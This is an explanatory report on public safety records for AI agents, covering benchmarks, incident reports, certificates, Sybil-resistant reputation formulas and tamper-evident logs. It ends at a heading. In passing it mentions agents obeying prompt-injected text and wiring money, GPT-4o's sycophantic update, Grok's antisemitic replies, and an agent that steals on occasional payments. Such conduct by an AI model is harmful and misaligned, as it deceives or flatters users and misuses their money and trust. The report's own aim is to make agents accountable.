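# Public Records of AI Agent and Developer Safety: Benchmarks, User Reports and Certification

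## What a public safety record for AI agents would hold

A public safety record for AI agents is a collection of entries, open to anyone, about how safely particular agents and their developers behave. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps by using tools, accounts or other software. For example, it might compare prices in a web browser and then place an order, or find a fault in a program and write the patch. Its developer is the organisation that builds the agent or the model it runs on. The custodian runs the record and decides what to admit, correct or remove. The custodian could be a company, a public agency, a consortium or a network of participants bound by shared software rules.

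An AI agent may send an email or move money before its user can catch a mistake, whereas a chatbot's user can decide what to do with a bad answer. Agents also adapt to loosely worded instructions, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, so a buyer cannot predict what an agent will do from its instructions alone. Its past conduct is some help. A firm that wants an agent to handle refunds would like to know whether it has paid the wrong people before. Someone about to give an agent an email password would like to know whether it has ever obeyed commands that an attacker hid in a message, which is known as prompt injection. Chan and colleagues suggest that weaker agents may be easier for stronger ones to manipulate in this way, so a user might want an agent to check another agent's capabilities before doing business with it.

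In aviation, regulators and operators can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its incident and maintenance history, which helps them judge whether it is safe. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) models an identifier for AI systems on the tail number. People could attach attributes to the identifier, such as test results, certifications or past incidents.

### Four kinds of entry

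A benchmark result is a score on a fixed set of tasks. Developers, academics and testing firms all produce these results using a harness, the software that gives the agent its tasks, runs it and scores the result. The tester claims only that this version of the agent, in this harness, got this score on these tasks on this date. Such an entry can go out of date at the agent's next update. It can also lose its value without an update if the tasks become public and end up in training data.

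User reports can come from anyone who has dealt with an agent or been harmed by its actions, and they range from star ratings to technical write-ups. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) distinguishes flaws from incidents, which such reports often conflate. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that makes it possible to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is a real event in which the system contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation. For example, an agent that obeys text hidden in a PDF has a flaw, and an incident occurs if it wires a company's money because of that text. Ratings become outdated as the agent changes, but an incident still happened even if the developer has since fixed the flaw behind it.

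A safety recommendation advises developers, operators or users to change something, and it normally comes from people who have investigated a failure. The investigators claim that a certain weakness contributed to the harm and that a certain change would make a repeat less likely. A recommendation can remain useful after the version that prompted it is replaced, because other agents may share the weakness. Its status can go out of date, so someone has to keep checking whether the developer has acted on it. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) invited comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would turn confidential incident reports into such recommendations.

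A certificate is an assessor's statement that an agent or organisation met a particular standard at a particular time. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, says that surveillance audits for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, are typically annual and that recertification takes place every three years. AIUC-1, a newer standard for agents themselves, combines an annual audit with quarterly retests. The security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest because the certificate reflects only the audit. A developer may update the agent many times between assessments.

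An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party that something is true of an agent or developer. Any of the four kinds of entry can take that form. The signature establishes who made the statement, but not whether it is correct. A scorecard is a published grading of developers or agents by outside experts against fixed criteria. The experts build it from entries and other evidence, so it is a judgement made from a record rather than a kind of entry.

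### The agent's record and the developer's

A safety record for an agent can't replace one for its developer, or the reverse, because a careful company can release a bad agent and a careless one can avoid problems for a while by luck. The agent's record would include how often it leaks private data under test, while the developer's would include whether anyone answers when a researcher reports the leak. Of the two certificates just described, Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 attests to the agent itself, while ISO 42001 covers the management system around it.

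An agent often has more than one developer. Almost all of the thirty products in the AI Agent Index (2025) depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which most of the product makers do not build. When such an agent fails, the fault may lie in the model, the product maker's prompt and tools, or the customer's settings. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that every agent come with a "bill of materials" naming its provider, its underlying models and the evaluations it has gone through.

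The custodian also has to choose the level at which to file an entry. Chan, Kolt and colleagues list several levels for incidents alone: one running instance of a system (roughly, one chat session), one user, one dated version, or every version of a system. An incident filed under a single session will help few later buyers, while one filed under the model family will be linked to dozens of products that may have had nothing to do with it.

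Keeping a developer's record alongside the agent's can also deter whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that tracking past conduct works only where identity persists, because an agent can otherwise re-enter the market under a new identity. Replacing a known company is usually more trouble than renaming an agent, which takes minutes, though a shell company can also be cheap.

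### How an old entry stops describing the agent

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) begins with a personal agent that moves from a laptop to a server, has its reasoning model replaced and resumes an unfinished task in a different harness. Its user still regards it as the same agent, so the paper defines an agent's identity by its lasting memory and code, and treats the model and harness as replaceable. This view may be right for the user, but it is awkward for a safety record because benchmarks measure behaviour, and the paper also acknowledges that the model and harness shape the agent's current behaviour.

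A model can change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) tracked "deepseek-chat", the name programmers use to call one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A score filed under that name at the start no longer describes the model that programmers get when they use it. Testing an update before release does not guarantee that old entries still apply. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became markedly more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the pre-launch evaluations had "generally looked good". The company began withdrawing the update within days, so a rating of ChatGPT from that time describes a version that most later readers of the rating would never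 use.

A few lines of instruction can have a comparable effect. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic replies on X. Its developer, xAI, traced the behaviour to outdated instructions that a software update had restored, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An annual or quarterly audit could easily miss a change that short.

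The software around a model also affects its safety scores, though less predictably. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task into pieces and gives each to a separate call of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. On questions testing for sycophancy, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of this is a measurement artefact, because splitting the task often removed the multiple-choice options from the question. Still, a custodian could not have predicted from the direct scores which models would gain and which would lose, and would need to retest a model in a new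 scaffold to find out whether its old score still holds.

The obvious remedy is to tie every entry to an exact version, but the custodian depends on developers for this. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one in the safety documents. The obstacle does not seem to be technical, since the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the files that lets an evaluator check later whether they have changed. For an agent, the fingerprint would also have to cover the prompt and tools.

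User reports are similarly vague. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access channel (website, programming interface or another company's product) and location to fix a problem. Most of the twelve reporting systems in that survey had a standard field only for the model's name.

### Five jobs

Keeping any record requires five jobs: identifying the subject, admitting entries, storing them, combining them into a judgement, and correcting errors. Each job can be done by one body or shared among many, and the choice can differ from job to job.

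Agents can be identified through a central platform. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that China's 2026 guidance on agents calls for one where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certification. At the other extreme, an agent's owner creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public one, and whoever holds the private key can prove control of the identity. Hadfield and colleagues describe a scheme in between, in which third-party registries issue identifiers that work like licence plates. A passer-by can't tell from the identifier who is responsible for the agent, but that person can be traced when there is cause. They also note that an agent, unlike a car, can be copied, split into diverging versions or merged with another, so the registry has to decide which of the resulting agents inherits the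 history.

Admission rules determine who may add to the record. A custodian can have staff check each report, but this is slow and lets the staff's preferences influence what is admitted. An open system accepts anything from anyone with a valid key, so it is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many false identities to gain influence.

A public safety record could use one database or many synchronised copies. In an append-only log, people can add entries, but nobody can change or delete one without detection. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, object that signatures on entries do not stop a log's operator from quietly leaving some out. They would keep the bulky evidence in ordinary distributed storage and put short cryptographic commitments to it on a blockchain, a ledger that no single participant controls.

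Combining entries requires the most judgement. Chishti and colleagues describe two agents competing for a security audit. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, as checked by automated tests. The second has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but also 30 security audits, of which expert reviewers passed 85 per cent. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. Chishti and colleagues' design favours the second, because it keeps a separate history for each type of work and gives more weight to stricter checks. A custodian could impose such a formula on everyone, or publish the raw entries and let readers apply their own.

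A false accusation in an append-only log can't be removed. It can only be withdrawn in a later entry, which helps only readers whose software checks for withdrawals. Someone must also have the authority to withdraw it, whether that is the original author, an appeals panel, or voters.

Designers already mix these choices. *Beyond DNS* (2025) separates the question of where an agent's facts are stored from the question of who vouches for them. In its single-industry version, a consortium runs the registry and accredited outside bodies supply the certifications. In the reverse arrangement, which exists at least in proposals, a blockchain holds the entries and one company decides who may write them. Calling a record "decentralised" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which of the jobs is decentralised.

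Several existing efforts cover part of such a record. According to *AgentValve* (2026), ERC-8004 specifies three blockchain registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback and one for requests to verify agents' work. The AI Agent Index is a scorecard-like survey in which experts document agents using public information and correspondence with developers. FLARE-AI offers a single form for reporting flaws to many recipients at once. The Cloud Security Alliance recognises holders of the AIUC-1 certificate in its public STAR Registry. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies organisations. The Shared AI Findings Exchange is still a draft.

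### An invented example

Suppose a small firm wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices and finds a candidate in a public record. The agent's entry lists a score of 94 per cent on a safety benchmark, forty user ratings averaging 4.7 out of 5, one incident report and one current certificate. Before trusting any of these, the firm's bookkeeper would need to know a lot that the entry may not include.

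- For the benchmark score: which version of the agent took the test, with what prompt and tools, who ran the harness, and whether this was the only run or the best of many. The bookkeeper would also need to see the failures. If the other 6 per cent were harmless requests that the agent refused, they are a nuisance. If they were fraudulent invoices that it paid, the agent is unusable.

- For the ratings: whether forty people wrote them or one person with forty accounts, whether each had really used the agent, and whether they were rating its safety or its convenience. Even honest ratings reveal little about rare failures. Say that the agent misdirects one payment in a thousand, independently of the others, and that each user rated it after ten payments. The forty users have then seen 400 payments between them, and the chance that none went astray is 0.999 to the power of 400, or about 67 per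 cent.

- For the incident: the agent's exposure, meaning how much people use it. One misdirected payment in 200 is a rate of 0.5 per cent; one in two million is 0.00005 per cent. A rival with a clean page may simply have no customers, or customers with nowhere to complain. The bookkeeper would want to know as well whether anyone confirmed the report, whether the cause lay in the model, the product or the customer's settings, and whether the developer has fixed it.

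- For the certificate: who assessed the agent and who paid them, against which standard, and whether the assessment covered the agent or only its developer's management procedures. It matters whether the payment function was within its scope, when the last retest took place, and what has changed since.

The firm also needs to compare the dates of the entries. The score might come from January, the incident from a version released in June, and the certificate from an audit in between, with the ratings spread across the year. Each entry could be accurate and still describe a different configuration from the one the firm would be buying.

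The page has no safety recommendation. Investigators may have looked into the incident and found nothing that needed changing, or nobody may have investigated. The bookkeeper could tell which only if the custodian also recorded which incidents had been investigated, and by whom.

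## What theory says about open ratings and paid certificates

The bookkeeper in that example could not tell whether forty ratings came from forty people, or how much the certificate meant. Economists and computer scientists have studied both problems for decades, mostly in online auctions, file-sharing networks and markets for consumer goods. Their models make strong simplifying assumptions, some of which fit a safety record for AI agents better than others.

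### Counting people without an authority

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asks how a participant in a network can tell whether two strangers are really separate participants when nobody can vouch for anyone's identity. In his model, any participant can broadcast a message to all the others, nobody can block it, and everyone can use cryptography. Honest participants present one identity each, but attackers present as many as they can get accepted. The model favors the defenders, so an attack that works in it should also work on a real network.

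Signatures don't help, because anyone can create as many key pairs as they like. The one direct test is to set a task that a single party could not manage alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at once. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for a cheap phone, someone who rents a thousand times as much computing power gets a thousand identities.
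- If the tests do not all take place at the same time, the number has no limit, because the attacker can use one machine for one identity after another.
- If newcomers can get in when q accepted members vouch for them, then q attackers can admit as many false identities as they please.
- Honest vouchers can fail too if they don't coordinate their tests. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100.

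To prevent these attacks, participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test every identity at the same moment, and each identity would need more participants to vouch for it than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system. They look even less realistic for AI agents, since one participant may have only a laptop and another may own a data centre.

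The alternative is to rely on an authority, which can be implicit. A network that tells its members apart by internet address relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and it can lose its protection if the rules for assigning them change. Likewise, a safety record that accepts reviews only from holders of a business bank account relies on the banks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that an authority gives each party only one identity, and that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person.

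Central control alone doesn't keep false identities out. *Distributed Computing Column 43* gives Amazon's recommendations as an example of a central system that remains vulnerable, and notes that tying accounts to people requires checking private information such as credit card numbers. With AI agents, the custodian must also decide what counts as one reviewer. A company may run 500 agents with 500 keys without forging any identities, and if each agent can file a review, the company has 500 votes.

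### Why newcomers start under suspicion

A false identity can be useful even to someone who has only one at a time, because they can whitewash a bad reputation by starting again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999, journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick analyze how this harms everyone else.

In their model, a large population plays many rounds. In each round, players are randomly paired, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets 0. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, some players leave permanently and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can freely switch to a new name, and others can't tell them from real newcomers. Players also occasionally make mistakes.

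Nearly everyone cooperates when names are fixed, because other players can punish a cheat in the next round. But a player who can freely change names can cheat and then be welcomed again as a newcomer. The whole population could threaten to stop cooperating after any act of cheating, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everybody. The remaining option is to make being new unpleasant, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them without penalty.

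In this example, one player in ten leaves after each round, and an established player who meets a newcomer exploits them with probability q. Cheating an established partner gains a player 1 point. The player has a 0.9 chance of reaching the next round, where a newcomer earns 1.9q points less than an established player. A player therefore gains nothing by cheating if 0.9 × 1.9q is at least 1, which requires q to be at least about 58 per cent. Exploiting newcomers at that rate lowers the population's average score from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better.

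These dues fall on honest newcomers as well as cheats. In a safety record, an agent with no history therefore has to rank below one with a good history, even if the new agent's developer has done nothing wrong. The dues could be a discount, a deposit or a period of unpaid work. In the model, making newcomers give something up to established players is more efficient than starting them on small jobs, although small jobs sound fairer.

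An entry fee for each new name could replace the bad treatment of newcomers. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat also keeps out honest players who are poor, and AI developers range from giant companies to lone programmers. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person one lasting pseudonym per field of activity, using cryptography so that it can't learn which pseudonym belongs to whom. Cooperation is then almost as high as with fixed names. The intermediary must still verify that each applicant is a new person, which brings back Douceur's problem.

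### Formulas that ignore names

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of formulas cannot take in all the ratings and give the false ones little weight. In their setting, participants assign each other amounts of trust, and a function turns the resulting network into scores and a ranking. The function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on participants' names. An attacker can create extra identities, let them rate one another freely, and divide among them the trust that others have given the attacker.

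Loiseau (2016) states the strong form of the result in the lecture slides *Network Economics*: no symmetric function can stop attackers from improving their rank this way, even if they can add only one identity. The theorem excludes the trivial function that gives everyone the same score, which prevents this attack but can't rank anyone.

A symmetric scoring function, which ignores participants' names, is vulnerable if an attacker can add many identities. A low-ranked attacker can create a counterpart for every participant in the network and have the counterparts rate one another just as the real participants do. The two networks are then identical, so the function has to give the fake top agent the same score as the real one. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable, as is a plain average of star ratings.

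The theorem shows that an attack exists, but the attack may be expensive or easy to spot, though on existing agent registries a false review costs a few cents at most. A custodian can charge for reviews or look for suspicious patterns. Christiano (2016) observes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems have no protection except secret algorithms, low stakes or side information about who is malicious. A public safety record would have high stakes, and its readers could hardly check a secret formula.

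### EigenTrust and its starting points

To get around the theorem, a formula has to treat some names differently from others. Designers usually choose a few participants to trust from the start, and the formula extends trust to those they rate well, then to those whom the newly trusted participants rate well, and so on. False identities gain nothing by praising each other until someone already trusted gives them a good rating.

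The best-known example comes from file sharing. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), have each participant i subtract its bad dealings with participant j from its good ones, which gives s_ij. Negative totals become zero, and i's totals are then scaled so that they add up to 1:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0)

So c_ij is the share of i's trust that goes to j. The participants' scores, t, come from repeating the following step until they stop changing:

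t(k+1) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(k) + a p

Here C is the table of all the c_ij, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. The list p contains the starting shares, which add up to 1, and a is the fraction of trust that returns to the starting points at each step. Your score is the sum of the trust other participants give you, weighted by their own scores, plus your share of the starting trust.

In an example with four participants (Ana, Ben, Cal and Dov), Ana has had five good dealings with Ben and five with Cal, so she gives each of them half her trust. Ben splits his equally between Ana and Cal. Cal has had eight good dealings with Ana and two with Dov, so he gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Dov trusts only Ana. Ana is the only starting point, with a score of 1, and a = 0.2. After one step, Ana has 0.2, while Ben and Cal have 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 each. In the second step, Dov gets his first trust, 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.064,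 from Cal. The scores settle at the values in the first column of the table.

Dov then creates 96 false identities. He divides all his trust equally among them, and each gives all its trust to him. The last two columns show the same attack on a version that gives every identity an equal share of p, with no chosen starting point.

| | Ana as start, before | Ana as start, after | Equal shares, before | Equal shares, after |
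|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.488 | 0.415 | 0.399 | 0.010 |
| Ben | 0.195 | 0.166 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Cal | 0.273 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.008 |
| Dov | 0.044 | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.436 |
| 96 false identities together | – | 0.083 | – | 0.541 |

With equal shares the formula is symmetric, and Dov moves from last place to first. With Ana as the starting point, he stays behind the other three because trust reaches his cluster only through his two good dealings with Cal. His score still more than doubles, since that trust now circulates among his own identities instead of passing back to Ana. One false identity would have had the same effect as 96. If the custodian had set a pass mark of 0.1, the attack would have succeeded.

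Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated file-sharing networks. When 40 per cent of the participants were attackers who vouched for one another, about 87 per cent of downloads were fakes if users chose their sources at random, and about 10 per cent if they used EigenTrust's scores. Honest users' mistakes would have produced 5 per cent even without attackers. In another test, attackers who served good files half the time raised the share of fakes to 28 per cent. Attackers needed even less effort if some of them served only good files and used the reputation they earned to vouch for others who served fakes.

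Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address an attacker who sends a virus once in a hundred requests and behaves properly the rest of the time. They considered this a minor problem for networks that mostly traded music and films. For a safety record it is close to the main problem, because an agent that pays 99 invoices correctly and steals the money for the hundredth would score well.

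The formula also sets negative totals to zero, so a customer gives an agent that deleted their files the same trust as an agent they have never used. The method assumes that participants who behave well also rate others honestly. That may be a fair assumption about honesty, but an agent that is good at bookkeeping has no special ability to judge whether another agent resists prompt injection.

### Who chooses the starting points

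Someone had to choose Ana as a starting point. Kamvar and colleagues suggest picking very few starting points, such as the network's designers, and warn against including any member of a malicious group, but they leave open how to choose them. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) do not regard EigenTrust as fully distributed because someone has to choose these starting points.

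The choice of starting points would matter a lot in a safety record. An honest agent whose users have no link to the starting points scores zero, however many of those users vouch for it. If established developers set up the record, the agents they already know begin with an advantage, and a rival can do little except seek those developers' favour. A starting point may also become untrustworthy later.

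*ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025), a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, lets whoever organises a joint task choose a gatekeeper and accept only agents connected to that gatekeeper by a chain of endorsements, so no single body decides for everyone. However, the endorsements attach to a name, and anyone who acquires the name inherits them. Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes work expire within 90 days.

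With personal gatekeepers, there is no longer one public score. Two buyers could get opposite answers about the same agent, and a first-time buyer who knows nobody would probably copy someone else's gatekeeper.

### Limiting the loss instead of correcting the score

Another approach treats endorsements as pipes that carry trust, each with a limited capacity. An agent's score is the largest flow that can reach it from a starting point. Loiseau notes that attackers cannot raise their own score under this "max-flow" rule by adding identities, but they can still improve their rank. For example, suppose the starting point trusts agent V up to 5 and agent W up to 3, and V trusts W up to 4. V scores 5 and W scores 3 + 4 = 7. V then creates a second identity, which receives no trust, and moves its endorsement of W to that identity. W's score falls to 3, while V's stays at 5, so V now ranks higher.

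Stannat and colleagues describe max-flow as safe for rank as well, which this example contradicts, but they also object that V could pass its trust on to a thousand false identities, each with a score of 5. No single score would be too high, yet buyers who rely on the scores one at a time could lose a thousand times as much.

*AgentValve* closes this gap by using up capacity whenever money moves. It limits how much money buyers have at risk rather than trying to make scores accurate. Each endorsement has a capacity in dollars. A payment goes through only if chains of endorsements from the buyer to the seller have enough free capacity. The payment then reserves that capacity on every link, so no other payment can rely on it at the same time. If honest agents have two links to an attacker, each with a capacity of $10, they can lose at most $20 in total. This holds even if the attacker creates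 10,000 identities behind those links, because payments to all of them share the same $20.

The buyer's feedback determines what happens to the reserved capacity:

- Positive feedback frees it and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth as much as the payment.
- Neutral feedback only frees it.
- Negative feedback destroys it, so the attacker can't use the same trust again.

New sellers get their first capacity from "trust roots", agents that the protocol treats as honest, and pay a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity. The fee resembles the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick discuss, but it grows with the harm the newcomer could do.

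Malicious buyers could try to destroy the links between honest agents by leaving negative feedback. They must first gain entry by paying honest sellers, and for each dollar they pay, they can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity, where H is the maximum number of links in a chain. With chains of up to four links, buyers who paid $100 could destroy at most $300 of capacity. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, buyers' exposure stayed within its limit, and approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

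An attacker can raise the limit, though, by doing $1,000 worth of good work, earning $1,000 of new capacity from satisfied buyers, and then stealing that much. If cheated buyers miss the feedback deadline, the protocol treats their silence as neutral and frees the capacity for use on the next victim. The more serious weakness for safety is that AgentValve counts only the payment as a loss, so if someone pays an agent $5 to tidy up a database and loses the database, the protocol counts a loss of $5.

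### When silence gives a bad agent away

Developers can also publish evidence about their own agents, and they may be tempted to publish only what flatters them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) independently argued that this would not work, because buyers can learn from what a seller leaves out.

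Suppose five agents are worth $0, $25, $50, $75 and $100 to a buyer, depending on how safe they are. Each developer knows its own agent's value and can prove it for free, perhaps with a test that outsiders can repeat. Buyers know the five possible values but not which agent has which, and they pay what they expect an agent to be worth.

If every developer stayed silent, each agent would sell for the average, $50. The developers of the $75 and $100 agents would do better to publish. Buyers would then know that a silent developer's agent is worth $0, $25 or $50, which averages $25, so the developer of the $50 agent would publish as well. The average for the last two would fall to $12.50, and the developer of the $25 agent would publish too. Only the developer of the worst agent would still be silent, and buyers would infer that the agent is worth $0. Economists call this unravelling.

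It can stop early for several reasons, one of which is that publishing may cost money. If a credible test costs $30, the developers of the two best agents still publish, but the developer of the $50 agent would have only $20 left after paying for the test, less than the $25 they would earn by not publishing.

Buyers may also not know whether a developer has a result to hide. Suppose half of all developers, good and bad alike, have never run the test. An agent with no published result then sells for about $39, and developers who know their agents are worth $0 or $25 can withhold their results and pass as untested.

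Developers can withhold a result even more safely if buyers don't know the test exists or don't wonder why the result is missing. The argument also depends on developers being unable to lie, and reporting only the best of twenty runs comes close to lying. Buyers must also agree on what counts as better. An agent that refuses many requests may be ideal for a bank but useless to a security researcher, so a missing refusal rate isn't clearly a bad sign.

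A custodian can restore some of these conditions. It can list the same tests on every agent's page and leave a blank where a result is missing. It could also require developers to register a test before running it, so readers can tell "never tested" from "tested but not published".

### A certifier that profits by revealing little

Buyers may not believe a developer's own tests, so developers pay certifiers to check them. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) examines how much a certifier would choose to publish if it had no competitors. In the model, the certifier can measure quality perfectly and never lies. It announces in advance its fee and how much of each result it will publish. Sellers know the quality of what they sell and decide whether to pay, and buyers know these terms.

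Suppose that, for the same five agents, the certifier publishes only which developers have certificates. Buyers assume that an agent without one is the $0 agent. If all five developers have certificates, each agent sells for the average, $50, so the certifier can charge each developer almost $50. They all pay, because they would get nothing without a certificate, and the certifier takes in nearly $250.

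Suppose instead that the certifier publishes exact values. It can earn at most $112.50, by charging a fee of $37.50 that only the developers of the three best agents will pay. The developer of the $100 agent then keeps $62.50, compared with almost nothing under the uninformative certificate. The certifier therefore earns more than twice as much by revealing nothing, largely at the expense of the best developers.

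The certifier still has a reason to reject very bad agents. If a sixth agent were so dangerous that a buyer would lose $60 by using it, passing all six would lower their average value to about $32 and the certifier's income to $190, so the certifier would prefer to fail the dangerous one. In Lizzeri's general result, too, a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality meets a minimum standard. Competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything.

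A certificate like this protects buyers from agents that do more harm than good, but doesn't help them choose among the rest. In Lizzeri's model, sellers can't change the quality of what they sell. If developers could change how safe their agents are, they would have little reason to make them safer than the certificate requires.

The certifier's power depends on buyers expecting the worst of an uncertified agent. If they assumed it was about average, nobody would pay for an uninformative certificate. Large customers that require certificates without reading them could therefore make it easier to sell uninformative ones. The record's custodian could counter this by admitting certificates only with the full test results attached, but certifiers that earn more by reporting only a pass might then stay out of the record. Unlike the certifier in Lizzeri's model, real certifiers may also shade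 results in favor of the clients who pay them, a problem that field studies of auditors have examined.

### Why developers hide incidents

Unravelling works poorly for incidents. A developer can prove that it got a good benchmark score, but not that it had no incidents. A clean page looks the same whether the developer had no incidents or hid them. Developers therefore face little penalty for staying silent, but may face a large one if they report an incident.

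Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $1 million in lost sales, and that 10 per cent of unreported incidents come to light anyway. If buyers punish a discovered incident no more than a reported one, hiding costs $100,000 on average, and a developer that cares only about money will hide. More generally, let P be the cost of reporting an incident, d the chance that a hidden one comes out, and Q the extra penalty for having hidden it. Reporting pays only if

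P ≤ d (P + Q)

With d at 10 per cent, Q has to be at least nine times P, or $9 million in this example. A record that punishes reported incidents more heavily raises P, so developers lose more by reporting honestly. It also distorts comparisons, because a developer that searches its logs and reports forty incidents looks worse than one that rarely searches and so reports only two.

**Mandatory reporting** raises Q by making it an offence to hide an incident. But the duty can only cover incidents the developer knows about, and a developer that keeps fewer logs will know about fewer incidents. Regulators can also require logging, but then someone has to inspect the logs. It may be more effective to raise d by giving users, researchers and employees their own ways to report. If half of all hidden incidents came out, Q would need to be only $1 million.

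**Credit for disclosure** lowers the cost of reporting. In the example, a credit worth $900,000 would make reporting as cheap as hiding even with no extra penalty. But a developer that loses only $100,000 for each incident it reports has less reason to prevent the next one. It might also collect credit by reporting dozens of trivial incidents that cost it nothing to admit. The custodian could give credit only for reports that investigators find useful, but it would have to pay for the investigators. Most of P may also be outside the custodian's control, because the custodian can promise not to mark a developer down but can't promise that buyers won't leave.

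**Confidentiality** keeps reports from buyers. Investigators can still learn from the reports and publish recommendations, as the Shared AI Findings Exchange would do. This seems the best of the three for finding out what goes wrong, but it doesn't help the bookkeeper, who wants to know which agent misdirected a payment. It can also fail if the details of an incident identify the developer.

A custodian could combine these replies by keeping reports of near misses confidential and requiring public reports of serious harm. Developers would then want to classify serious incidents as near misses. The custodian would need its own access to the evidence to catch misclassified incidents, since developers usually hold the logs that show how serious an incident was.

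## What cryptographic and registry designs can and cannot prove

Developers usually hold the evidence about their own agents, and the record's custodian controls how much of it readers see. Cryptography can reveal when either changes a published entry. It is much less effective at detecting entries that were false from the start or missing entirely.

### Hashes, signatures and trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A reader who saved the hash of an incident report last year can therefore check whether today's version is the same document without having a copy of the original.

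To sign documents, an author creates a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Software computes a signature from the private key and the document's hash. Readers use the public key to check that someone with the private key signed exactly this document. They still need someone to tell them whose key it is, and anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

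A custodian could hash the whole record as one file, but readers would then need the whole record to check a single entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries, then pairs of hashes, then pairs of those. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a specification for logs of website certificates, define the tree for any number of entries. With eight, it looks like this:

```
                root
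            /          \
       h1234            h5678
       /   \            /   \
    h12     h34      h56     h78
    / \     / \      / \     / \
   h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on up to the root, which depends on every entry. The custodian signs the root and publishes it.

If entry 3 reports a misdirected payment, the custodian can prove that the report is in the log by giving the reader h4, h12 and h5678. The reader hashes the report to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, then h12 with h34 to get h1234, and finally h1234 with h5678. If the result matches the signed root, the report is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about twenty. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such trees to the actions of AI agents, cites earlier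 work on tamper-evident logs in which a log of 80 million events had proofs of only 3 kilobytes.

The custodian must also be able to prove that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The custodian supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reader hashes h1234 with h56 and checks the result against the old root. The reader then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get the new root. If the custodian had rewritten entry 3 in the meantime, no single value of h1234 would produce both roots.

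### Certificate Transparency

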